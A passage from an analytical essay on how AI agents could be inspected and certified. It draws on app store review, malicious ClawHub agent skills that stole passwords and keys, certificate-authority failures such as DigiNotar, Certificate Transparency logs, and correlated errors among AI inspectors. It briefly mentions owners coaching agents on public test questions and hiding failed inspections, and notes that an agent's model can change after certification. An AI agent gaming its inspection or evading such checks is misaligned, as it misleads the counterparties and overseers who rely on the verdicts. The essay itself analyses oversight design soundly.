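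Governments have been less specific. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could meet its terms after helping to design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, so she would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but her description of the gap is fair. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public.

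More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter about access in September 2026. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they want each company to use several evaluation groups, give every group the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave evaluators in full control of what they write.

Inspectors could also be required to announce every inspection when it starts and to report if the agent's owner ends it early. The owner could still do so, but those who deal with the agent would know, and could treat the missing verdict with the same suspicion as a refusal to be inspected.

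## What happens when the marketplace does the inspecting?

An inspector who fails the customs supplier can refuse it a certificate, but the supplier can still trade with any wholesaler that doesn't ask for one. A marketplace operator that does the inspecting can also bar the supplier from the marketplace. App stores have inspected software with this power since 2008, and markets for AI agents' add-ons have begun to do the same.

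### How an app store reviews an app

A developer who wants to sell an iPhone app registers with Apple and submits the app. Software compares it with other apps and looks for malicious patterns, and human reviewers check it against Apple's rules. If it passes, Apple lists it in the store. Updates also go through review, and Apple can remove the app or close the developer's account at any time.

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million of them, including nearly 800,000 updates. Apple also says it closed 193,000 developer accounts that year over suspected fraud.

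Apple has power that the customs inspector lacks. It can keep a rejected app off most iPhones, and it sees an update before customers do. It also learns from complaints and refund requests once people are using the app. Some developers still change an app's behaviour after approval. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a calculator, and later changed to defraud people.

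A platform that also controls the customer's software can go further. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) describes how Google's Chrome browser disables add-ons that Google has labelled malware, even if the user has already installed them. The inspector can revoke a certificate but can't stop a wholesaler's agent from paying.

### How long harmful items stay listed

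Apple's figures count what it caught, so they don't show how much it missed. The Chrome Web Store, Google's store for extensions (small programs that add features to the browser), is easier to study because an outside service keeps daily records of it. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) looked at 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, Google removed them 380 days after their last update, and in one case eight and a half years after.

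Hsu and colleagues call these figures a lower bound because an extension may have been harmful before its last update. The lower bound isn't quite certain, since older extensions could load material from elsewhere and might have turned harmful after their last update. The average also leaves out any malware that Google never found.

User ratings were little help in spotting malicious extensions. About half of these extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median rating of almost five out of five, the same as harmless ones.

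Google also seems to have made poor use of its earlier removals. Moreno and colleagues found 17,021 extensions still in the store that probably broke its rules, and 86% of them were identical or extremely similar to ones Google had already removed. Many of these only changed the page that opens in a new tab, so they may have been clutter rather than malware.

Malicious software removed from one store can remain available in others. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, found 11 malicious extensions that stayed in the store for Microsoft's Edge browser for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions. When the researchers reported seven that were still available, Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day.

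### What an operator gains by being lenient

A store that takes a commission, up to 30% in Apple's case, has a reason to approve apps, because it earns nothing from those it rejects and a larger catalogue attracts more customers. But if it also sells its own products, it has a reason to be strict with competitors, as Apple might be with Spotify, whose music service competes with Apple's.

Suppose a marketplace for customs agents takes 10 from each payment of 100, and its operator suspects that one supplier is a cheat. Leaving the supplier listed for another order earns 10. If the supplier is a cheat, the wholesaler may leave the marketplace, which would cost the operator 240 in future commissions. With *q* for the chance that the supplier is a cheat and *x* for the chance that a cheated wholesaler leaves, the operator profits from keeping the supplier as long as

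10 > *q* × *x* × 240.

If one in five cheated wholesalers leaves the marketplace, the operator should remove the supplier once *q* exceeds 20.8%, a slightly stricter limit than the wholesaler's own 23.1%. But if wholesalers have no other marketplace to go to and only one in twenty cheated wholesalers leaves, the operator profits from keeping the supplier until *q* reaches 83%.

### ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can run on their own computers. ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. A skill gives an agent written instructions, and often small programs, for a task such as filling in customs forms. It can often use whatever access the agent has, so a malicious skill may be able to read the user's files and passwords.

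At the beginning of 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish skills on ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 5 February, security researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that ClawHub had begun scanning skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google. According to OpenClaw's announcement, VirusTotal first looks for an existing report on exactly the same files. If it has none, a language model reads the whole package and describes what it does. ClawHub automatically approves a skill that the scan finds harmless, adds a warning to a suspicious one, and blocks downloads of a malicious one. It rescans every active skill daily,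 which the customs inspector couldn't afford to do at 500 per inspection. OpenClaw warned that a clean result did not mean a skill was safe.

In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 150,108 different skills from seven registries. Their scanner, MalSkills, flagged 620, and after reading all of these they judged 400 to be malicious. Three of the registries (ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory) claim to run security checks, but they contained 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills. ClawHub alone had 230 of these, or about six in every thousand skills collected from it.

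These counts rest on the researchers' judgement, because the platforms had not yet confirmed any of the 400. Some of the 230 may also have carried a warning, since ClawHub leaves suspicious skills available. The figures also don't show how many malicious skills the scans had already kept out. But they do show that a counterpart couldn't treat a ClawHub listing as proof that a skill was safe.

Removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove it from the agents that use it. Li and colleagues describe a malicious skill on Skills.sh that recorded more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The campaign behind it manipulated popularity rankings, so the real number may be lower. The hosting platforms took the skill down within twelve hours of hearing about it, but copies survived in other collections and on users' machines. Unlike Chrome, the registries couldn't disable those copies.

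### How far the scanners disagree

A registry could block more malicious skills by acting on every alarm, but scanners differ widely in which skills they flag. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared scan results from two registries in *Context Matters*. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the skills it scanned and OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.9%. On Skills.sh, one of the scanners flagged only 3.8%.

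The skills each registry attracts only partly explain the difference. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of those were each flagged by only one scanner. All five flagged just 33.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fault. TechInformed reports that the security firm Snyk found critical flaws exposing passwords or keys in 283 of 3,984 ClawHub skills. Such flaws may come from carelessness rather than malice.

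When so few skills are malicious, most warnings will be false even if the scanner catches every malicious skill. Wang and colleagues' count suggests that six ClawHub skills in a thousand are malicious, while OpenClaw's scanner flags 41.9% of skills. At those rates, at most about one warning in 70 would concern a malicious skill. The figure is rough because the two research teams collected their skills separately, but users who see a warning on two skills in five will probably learn to ignore it.

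Holzbauer and colleagues tried to filter out false alarms by checking whether a flagged skill fitted the software project it came from. Of 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, only 15 still looked suspicious after this check. Two researchers also reviewed 18 of the flagged projects by hand and considered them all harmless. The method doesn't work for ClawHub's skills, which have no such project to compare against. An attacker could also get around it by building a harmless-looking project around a malicious skill.

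Wang and colleagues tested six scanners more directly, on 100 skills they knew to be malicious and 100 they considered harmless.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged, of 100 | Harmless skills flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 92 | 5 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 93 | 22 |
| Caterpillar | 82 | 40 |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 40 | 50 |
| MASB | 9 | 10 |
| Nova-Proximity | 4 | 25 |

Nova-Proximity flagged six times as many harmless skills as malicious ones. As with TRUSTe's seal, a user would have done better to assume the opposite of its verdict. MalSkills performed best, but Wang and colleagues built both the scanner and the test, and they took the malicious examples from known attacks. In the larger collection, MalSkills flagged 620 skills, 220 of which turned out not to be clearly malicious. A registry that advertises security checks should at least publish which scanner it uses and how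 that scanner performs on a test like the one Wang and colleagues built.

### From skills to whole agents

App stores and skill registries examine a component on behalf of the person who installs it. The wholesaler isn't installing anything and wants to know about the supplier's whole agent. A supplier could build its agent entirely from clean skills and still keep the wholesaler's money. Skills matter to the wholesaler mainly because a malicious one could leak the wholesaler's shipping plans or take over an otherwise honest agent, so an inspector should check them along with several other things.

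Payment networks come closer to inspecting an agent for its counterpart, because they vouch for shopping agents to merchants. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, an approved agent signs each request it sends to a merchant. Visa says the merchant's main task is to verify that signature with the agent's public key. According to VentureBeat, merchants or the firms that run their websites check the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Visa said at the launch that the request also indicates that the agent is there to look at or buy a particular product, and carries data that helps the merchant recognise the customer.

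Mastercard's Agent Pay scheme works similarly. Mastercard tells developers that an agent must pass certification, which includes data privacy rules, before entering a registry that merchants can consult. This "shifts the verification burden from merchants to the payment networks". Mastercard has also published a way to check the intent behind a purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

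As with a signed agent card, the signature shows where the request came from, but not that the agent understood what its customer wanted or still runs the same model as when the network approved it. A merchant may not mind, because it mainly worries about fraud and getting paid. The network is checking something narrower than whether an agent is reliable, and is more likely to get it right.

In the customs market, these schemes would vouch for the wholesaler's purchasing agent to the supplier. But the wholesaler pays in advance, and it would still have no forecast of whether the documents will arrive. If it paid by card, it might be able to dispute the charge afterwards.

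A payment network has one advantage over any outside inspector, since it handles an agent's card purchases from many merchants and learns when customers dispute them. It could drop an agent whose purchases lead to unusually many disputes. These descriptions of the schemes come mostly from Visa and Mastercard themselves, and an independent study like the one of Chrome's store would be needed to show how well the schemes work.

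### Can a marketplace inspect without shutting out rivals?

An operator that decides which agents may trade can also use that power to protect its own business. In August 2020, Epic Games added its own payment option to its game Fortnite on the iPhone, avoiding Apple's 30% commission. Apple removed the game and Epic sued. In 2021 an American judge sided with Apple on most points and accepted security as a legitimate reason for controlling how apps reach iPhones. But she ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways to pay. In April 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed the order, partly by charging a commission of up to 27% on purchases made outside the app.

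Removing Fortnite protected Apple's income, and the payment option that prompted the removal wasn't malware. But Epic had switched the option on without showing it to Apple's reviewers, so Apple was also enforcing its rule against changing an app after approval. A marketplace needs such a rule for its reviews to be meaningful. An outsider can't easily tell from a single removal whether the rule served to protect Apple's income or its review process.

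The reply to this objection is that review achieves little unless products that fail it are also blocked. ClawHub put warnings on suspicious skills but left them available, and the extensions that Google removed could remain in Microsoft's store. Apple says that in one month it stopped 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside the App Store and approved alternatives. It doesn't say how many of those apps would have harmed anyone.

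The reply justifies excluding products that fail a safety check, but not those that merely avoid a fee. The European Union's Digital Markets Act partly separates the two. Since March 2024, Apple has had to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. It still checks the apps in those stores for basic safety, but the stores can accept apps that Apple's own rules would keep out. Arguments over fees have continued, and Apple announced more changes for apps in the EU in August 2026.

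Competition between marketplaces may improve inspection. The operator of the customs marketplace had good reason to remove a likely cheat when one in five cheated wholesalers would leave, but very little reason when almost none could. Marketplaces should therefore make it easy for customers to leave, as well as hard for bad suppliers to enter.

The same problem could arise with shopping agents. Mastercard says its framework lets approved agents buy from merchants while blocking untrusted traffic. A small developer's honest agent might be blocked because it hasn't been certified. A card network also has a commercial reason to prefer agents that pay by card over agents that use a cheaper method. Zhang and Xu's proposal would stop platforms from refusing a certified agent merely for being automated, but it would give little protection if the platform also controlled the certification. A network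 that rejects an agent should have to name the requirement the agent failed, so that the developer can fix the fault or challenge the decision.

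## What happens when one trusted certifier fails?

Web browsers rely on certificate authorities, the organisations that confirm who controls a domain name, to check that the computer answering as a bank's website belongs to the bank. Certificate authorities have done this since the 1990s, so their failures are well documented, and at least one proposal for registering AI agents copies their methods.

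### How a browser decides which sites are genuine

A website's operator creates a public key and a matching private key, then asks an authority for a certificate. The authority's software typically gives the operator a random code to post at a particular address on the site. If the software finds the code there, the authority signs a certificate linking the domain name to the public key. When a visitor arrives, the site sends the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The browser checks the name, the dates and the signature, which must lead back to an authority on a list that came with the browser or operating system.

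Almost any authority on that list can vouch for any site. Even if Google gets its certificates from the most careful authority, a browser will normally accept a certificate for google.com from the most careless one. Each site's security therefore depends on the least secure authority. If 100 authorities each have an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

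A wholesaler that accepted certificates from 20 inspectors would have the same problem. Suppose 19 of them are as careful as the customs inspector and one passes anyone who pays. If suppliers chose inspectors at random, the false-pass rate would rise only from 10% to 14.5%. But cheats would seek out the bad inspector, so all 300 would pass, along with 665 reliable suppliers. Only 68.9% of certified suppliers would be reliable, so choosing one of them would be slightly worse than choosing any supplier at random. The wholesaler can at least record who signed each certificate and stop accepting certificates from the bad inspector, which few people do with websites.

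### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the official investigation, reconstructs how DigiNotar failed.

An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that issued certificates on 1 July, and created the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates, but there may have been more. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that managed certificates. Someone had tampered with the logs, which were mostly stored on those servers, so a lack of suspicious entries did not rule out unauthorized activity.

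DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, after staff repaired a routine check that compared issued certificates with office records. It revoked the false certificates it knew about, hired a security firm, and by the end of July believed it had contained the incident. But it had missed a certificate that worked for Google's sites, which attackers used on a large scale against people in Iran from 4 August. They redirected traffic meant for Google, probably by feeding false addresses to the servers that look up site addresses. Most victims' browsers accepted the certificate, so the attackers could probably read the victims' email and collect their passwords.

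Browsers at 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of the requests coming from Iran, queried DigiNotar's server about the Google certificate, and the server reported that it was valid. As was standard practice, the server reported any certificate as valid unless DigiNotar had revoked it, even if DigiNotar had no record of issuing it. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the server to reject any certificate missing from its records. An inspector's service for confirming certificates should do the same from the start.

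The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Chrome had shown him. Unlike other browsers, Chrome ran an extra check on Google's own certificates. The next day, DigiNotar revoked the certificate that had triggered the warning. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September, and most browser makers that hadn't already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately, as the company had discovered it 40 days before the Gmail user's post.

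### Too widely used to drop

When DigiNotar failed, people who had probably never heard of it were deceived. A certifier can also be a single point of failure because so many people depend on it that nobody dares to remove it. CircleID's *A Look at the Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (2014) quotes a report that calls the first problem "weakest link" and the second "too big to fail". The report claimed that browsers could not withdraw trust from major authorities.

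The Dutch government found it hard to abandon DigiNotar even after publicly withdrawing its trust. The certificates DigiNotar had issued for government services were not revoked until 28 September, more than three weeks later. The tax administration kept using some DigiNotar certificates after November, with additional security measures.

Symantec was a far larger authority. In March 2017, Google engineers accused it of failing to supervise partners that issued certificates through its systems, and said that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec put the number at 127. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018, about 19 months after the accusation. In the meantime, Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, which replaced the certificates. DigiCert's *The Entrust Distrust* advertises that the company helped thousands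 of customers through the change, and offers similar help to customers of Entrust, the next large authority to lose browsers' trust.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, published on 27 June 2024, announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust. Keyfactor's *Google’s Distrust in Entrust* quotes Google's reasons, which included a pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) traces the problems to 2020. Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*.

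Google first set the cut-off for the beginning of November and later moved it to 12 November. Certificates issued before then still worked until they expired, and Google noted that sites could gain time by renewing with Entrust before the cut-off. Since certificates could last up to 398 days, the last ones would have expired in mid-December 2025, almost 18 months after the announcement.

Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within about a week of the Gmail user's post. Its small size was one reason they acted so quickly. Another was that attackers were using its certificates to spy on people, which nobody had shown of Symantec's or Entrust's. The later removals of Symantec and Entrust show that the 2014 report was too pessimistic. Browser makers can drop a major authority, but they do it slowly enough for its customers to move to another.

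A large inspector of agents would be harder to drop than Entrust was. Google could let Entrust's old certificates expire because they probably still belonged to the right sites. But if the customs inspector turns out to have been selling passes, her existing certificates do the harm. If wholesalers reject them all at once, the honest suppliers she certified lose their trade until someone else has inspected them. A website can get a new certificate in minutes, but reinspecting 1,000 suppliers at 500 each would cost 500,000 and take five inspectors a full year at 200 inspections each.

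Wholesalers could pay through escrow in the meantime. In the earlier example, escrow was worth slightly more to them than the inspector's verdicts. If they already have escrow set up, they can drop even a very large inspector.

### Who inspects the certificate authorities

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each maintain a list of accepted authorities through a root programme. To be listed, an authority must publish its procedures, have an outside auditor examine it every year, and report its mistakes publicly. Browser engineers and outsiders then question it about those reports.

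A certificate authority pays its auditor, so the auditor has some of the same incentives as a rating agency. However, browser makers make the final decision about which authorities to accept, and they don't depend on the authorities' fees. If they accept a bad authority, their own users suffer and may switch to another browser.

Browser makers' power comes from the software on people's devices. Google didn't need a law or a court order to act against Entrust. If Chrome shows a warning instead of a shop's website, the shop loses many of its customers, so it will switch to another certificate authority. The power therefore works best when an authority has competitors. Google could tell Entrust's customers to choose any of the many others on Chrome's list, whereas investors who lost faith in the rating agencies had few alternatives and often had to use ratings anyway.

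Google runs its own certificate authority, so it was judging a competitor. Mozilla had also complained about Entrust, which makes it less likely that Google acted only out of self-interest.

The firms that supply purchasing agents could maintain a similar list of accepted inspectors. A firm whose agent handles orders for thousands of wholesalers could force an inspector to explain why it passed an agent it should have failed. A single wholesaler that lost 100 could not. The conflict of interest would return if the firm also sold supplier agents, because it would be choosing who inspects its own products and its competitors'.

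### Certificate Transparency

After the DigiNotar attack, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes false certificates easier to find.

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several transparency logs.
2. Each log signs a promise to add the draft within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises in the finished certificate, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack them.
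4. Programs called monitors read every new entry and alert a domain's owner when a certificate for that domain appears.

The log hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which the log's operator signs. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. Because each round halves the number of hashes, the operator can prove that a log of a billion entries contains a given certificate by supplying about 30 hashes. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so monitors need to compare the signed hashes they receive.

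The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and the certificate works until somebody notices it and browsers are updated to reject it. Mittal says the system makes misbehaviour detectable afterwards but doesn't make the authorities honest. In September 2015, for example, Google discovered from the logs that Symantec had issued a test certificate for google.com without permission.

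The logs might have prevented most of the harm in the DigiNotar case. The intruder created the false Google certificate on 10 July, and the large-scale attack began on 4 August, so Google would have had more than three weeks to find the certificate. An attacker who knew about the logs would probably have struck sooner.

### Who would recognise a false verdict?

Google can spot a false certificate for google.com because it knows which certificates it asked for. Similarly, if someone stole an inspector's signing key and issued certificates for suppliers she had never examined, she could spot them by comparing a log of inspectors' certificates with her own records. DigiNotar made a similar comparison after repairing its check.

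It would help much less if she had examined a cheat and wrongly passed it. The supplier knows the verdict is false but has no reason to complain. The inspector either doesn't know or took a bribe. A wholesaler reading the log would see an ordinary pass and would discover the error only after losing its 100.

This difference comes from what the two kinds of certificate cover. Software can check who controls a domain name, but no such test exists for trustworthiness. Most fraudulent websites now have valid certificates because fraudsters do control their own domains. In a mailing-list discussion about certifying software, Szabo (1994), a computer scientist, called a guarantee of "integrity" meaningless and contrasted it with specific statements such as "this key belongs to XYZ". Another of his examples was a statement that nobody had found major security holes in code a certain person had examined.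 An inspector could have a similar certificate, based on what happened after she passed earlier agents.

A log would make such a record possible, because she couldn't later deny having passed a supplier. Suppose wholesalers report the results of 50 orders, each with a different supplier that she passed. If she is honest but mistakenly passes 10% of cheats, 4.3% of the suppliers she passes are unreliable, and the chance of six or more losses is about 2%. If she has sold enough passes to raise her false-pass rate to 50%, 18.4% are unreliable, and the chance of six or more losses is about 92%. Six losses would be a good reason to investigate her. But the reports would have to come from real customers, and the fake reviewers on ERC-8004 show how easily people can flood an open system with false reports.

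Mittal suggests making verdicts easier to check. The inspector would run a public test, record the random seed used to select the questions, and sign a transcript so that others could repeat the test and expose an invented result. But owners could coach their agents on the public questions. The inspector could also choose a test that makes the agent look good, and the transcript would not reveal that. Mittal concedes this last point, and accepts that counterparts have to rely on the inspector's authority where repeating a test is expensive.

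### Registering agents like websites

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose that AI agents act through a legal entity called an A-corp. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be party to a lawsuit. It would have a human owner on public record, but AI systems would run it. An AI manager would hold its master key and could issue other agents tokens that grant limited permissions, such as spending up to $100.

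A national registry would list each A-corp's owner and public keys, and could list what each agent may do. The state or a body it appoints would serve as the root of trust, like a certificate authority that browsers trust. Before paying, a wholesaler's agent would check the supplier's signature against the registry. The check would fail if the transaction exceeded the supplier agent's registered permissions.

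The web system is a good model for this because software can check keys, owners and spending limits. The wholesaler could use the registry to find out who is behind the supplier's agent and whether that agent can commit the supplier to a contract, but not whether the documents will arrive.

Registration doesn't show that the agent is the one an inspector examined, either. Arbel and colleagues consider it an advantage that a counterpart doesn't need to know whether the same AI is still at work, since the A-corp is responsible either way. But an inspector's certificate becomes unreliable when the AI changes. They reply, in effect, that an A-corp has property to lose, so its managers will share control only with AI systems that have the same goals, and badly run A-corps will go out of business. If they are right, a wholesaler could judge an A-corp by its record, as it would a company whose staff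 change. No A-corps exist yet, so this can't be tested.

A single official registry would avoid having a hundred authorities that can each vouch for everyone. But it would be even harder to drop than Symantec, especially since Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require agents to register and businesses to check. Their case for compulsion is strong, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had the chance to ask for its credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. However, if an intruder broke into the registry, as one did at DigiNotar, businesses would still be legally required to rely on it. The law should let them accept other proof of identity in such an emergency.

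### Szabo's case against trusted third parties

In *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes*, Szabo (2001) makes the broadest objection to inspectors, drawing on his experience of setting up a certificate authority. He endorses a proposal by Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to" when discussing security. A wholesaler that trusts an inspector is vulnerable to her mistakes, her dishonesty and anyone who steals her key.

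He adds that the third party usually costs far more than the rest of the system. In his time Verisign charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the software that used it cost a few dollars. The third party also decides who may take part. Designers should therefore first work out what they need a third party for, then give it as little to do as possible, and remove it if they can.

Szabo gives SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, as an example of security without a trusted certifier. SSH normally remembers a computer's key from the first connection and warns the user if the key later changes. An attacker could deceive the user on that first connection, but Szabo knew of no case in which this had compromised an SSH user's privacy.

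The best reply begins with his own concessions that the economy depends on organisations such as Visa and Underwriters Laboratories, which let strangers deal with each other, and that every security protocol relies on some third party. His complaint about price is also much weaker on the web, where the non-profit Let's Encrypt has given away certificates since 2015. SSH's method suits people who return to the same computer, but the wholesaler pays a new supplier 100 on the first order. The wholesaler also needs to know how the supplier will behave, which no cryptographic protocol can establish.

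Metzger (2010), in *Five Theses on Security Protocols*, goes further and claims that a third party's word is worth exactly the most it would have to pay for a mistake. This is wrong in the customs market, where an accurate inspector was worth 16.95 per supplier to the wholesaler even though the inspector paid nothing for her mistakes. The rule is sensible for an inspector whose accuracy nobody has measured.

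Szabo's advice about design still applies. Checking a domain name became cheap because software could do it, but an inspection that takes skilled people several days will remain expensive. The inspector should therefore do only what others can't do more cheaply. An enclave can report which files the supplier's agent has loaded, and an escrow firm can hold the payment. The wholesaler is then also vulnerable to the chip maker and the escrow firm, but their tasks are narrower than judging an agent's character. The wholesaler will notice quickly if the escrow firm releases a payment before the customs office has accepted the documents.

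## Are several inspectors safer than one?

A wholesaler that doesn't want to depend on one inspector could ask for verdicts from several. In the customs market, using several inspectors can make a certificate nearly perfect or worthless, depending on whether the inspectors make the same mistakes and whether the supplier can hide a bad verdict.

### Combining verdicts

As before, 700 of 1,000 suppliers are reliable, and each inspector passes 95% of the reliable suppliers and 10% of the unreliable ones.

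Suppose a supplier needs a pass from each of two inspectors whose errors are independent. Both pass a reliable supplier with probability 0.95² and an unreliable one with probability 0.1², so about 632 reliable suppliers and 3 unreliable ones get through. The probability that a certified supplier is reliable rises from 95.7% with one inspector to 99.5% (632/635) with two.

If the two inspectors make the same errors, they pass exactly the same suppliers, so the probability stays at 95.7% despite the cost of a second inspection.

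Now suppose there are twelve honest, independent inspectors, and a supplier may apply to all of them and show any one pass. The chance that at least one passes an unreliable supplier is 1 − 0.9¹², or 71.8%. About 215 of the 300 unreliable suppliers therefore get a certificate, along with nearly all the reliable ones. Only 76.5% of certified suppliers are reliable, just below the 76.9% at which the wholesaler breaks even. Bond issuers can shop for ratings in the same way.

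| Arrangement | Reliable suppliers certified | Unreliable suppliers certified | Reliable share | Wholesaler's gain per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 665 | 30 | 95.7% | 16.95 |
| Two with the same errors, both must pass | 665 | 30 | 95.7% | 16.95 |
| Two independent, both must pass | 632 | 3 | 99.5% | 18.65 |
| Three independent, two must pass | 695 | 8 | 98.8% | 20.01 |
| Twelve independent, any pass will do | 700 | 215 | 76.5% | 0 (no trade) |

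The arrangement with the most inspectors is the worst in the table. The number of inspectors matters less than the rule for combining their verdicts and whether failures come to light.

In the two-out-of-three arrangement, the third inspector is needed only when the other two disagree, which happens for about 120 suppliers in 1,000. Her main contribution is to pass honest suppliers that one of the other two wrongly failed.

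Adding inspectors soon stops being worth the cost, even if they are independent. Thirty wholesalers were enough to pay for one inspection at 500. A second inspection adds only 1.70 per supplier to each wholesaler's gain, so about 204 wholesalers would have to share its cost, even if only suppliers that pass the first inspection go on to the second.

### Bringing failures to light

At a fee of 500, cheats in the customs market wouldn't try one inspector after another in search of a pass, because each attempt brings in only 400 on average. But if an automated inspection cost 5, a cheat would keep applying until it passed. Preventing suppliers from hiding failed inspections therefore matters more as inspections get cheaper.

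If the wholesaler knows that a supplier passed one inspection and failed another, the probability that the supplier is reliable is only 55%, and the wholesaler declines to deal. An honest supplier that was unlucky can recover by passing another inspection, which raises the probability to 92%.

The inspectors would have to report each inspection when it starts and record it under the owner's name, not just the agent's. Otherwise an owner whose agent failed could change one word of the agent's instructions and present it as a new agent. Owners could still escape their record by registering a new company after every failure.

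### People who make the same mistakes

Finding independent inspectors is easier than making sure their errors are independent. Engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version failed on one in 1,000 inputs, independently of the others, any given pair would fail together on only one in a million.

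Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to read radar data and determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Given the programs' individual failure rates, about 126 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

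Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They tested one small program and did not conclude that the method never works.

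Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The 48 programs that qualified failed together on 429 inputs in a million. If their failures had been independent, the expected number was 115. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Inspectors who work from the same vague checklist could make the same mistakes for the same reason.

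A second inspector in the customs market can be useful without being fully independent, as long as she catches enough of the cheats the other one missed. She wrongly fails about 33 honest suppliers that the other inspector passed, each of which would have brought the wholesaler 30. To make up for this loss of almost 1,000, she must catch at least 10 of the 30 remaining cheats. If she catches fewer because she shares too many of the other inspector's errors, the wholesaler does better with one inspector, even if the second works for free.

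The wholesaler could measure the overlap by giving both inspectors agents with known faults. If no faulty agent gets past both in 300 trials, the wholesaler can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% would. Three independent inspectors should all pass the same faulty agent only once in 1,000 cases, but confirming that takes 3,000 trials. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence for software on which lives depend. A claim that many inspectors together almost never err deserves similar suspicion.

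### AI inspectors with the same blind spots

It is easy to add more AI inspectors, but they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

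Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. If this continues, AI inspectors will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a larger share of those mistakes will be ones that other inspectors also make.

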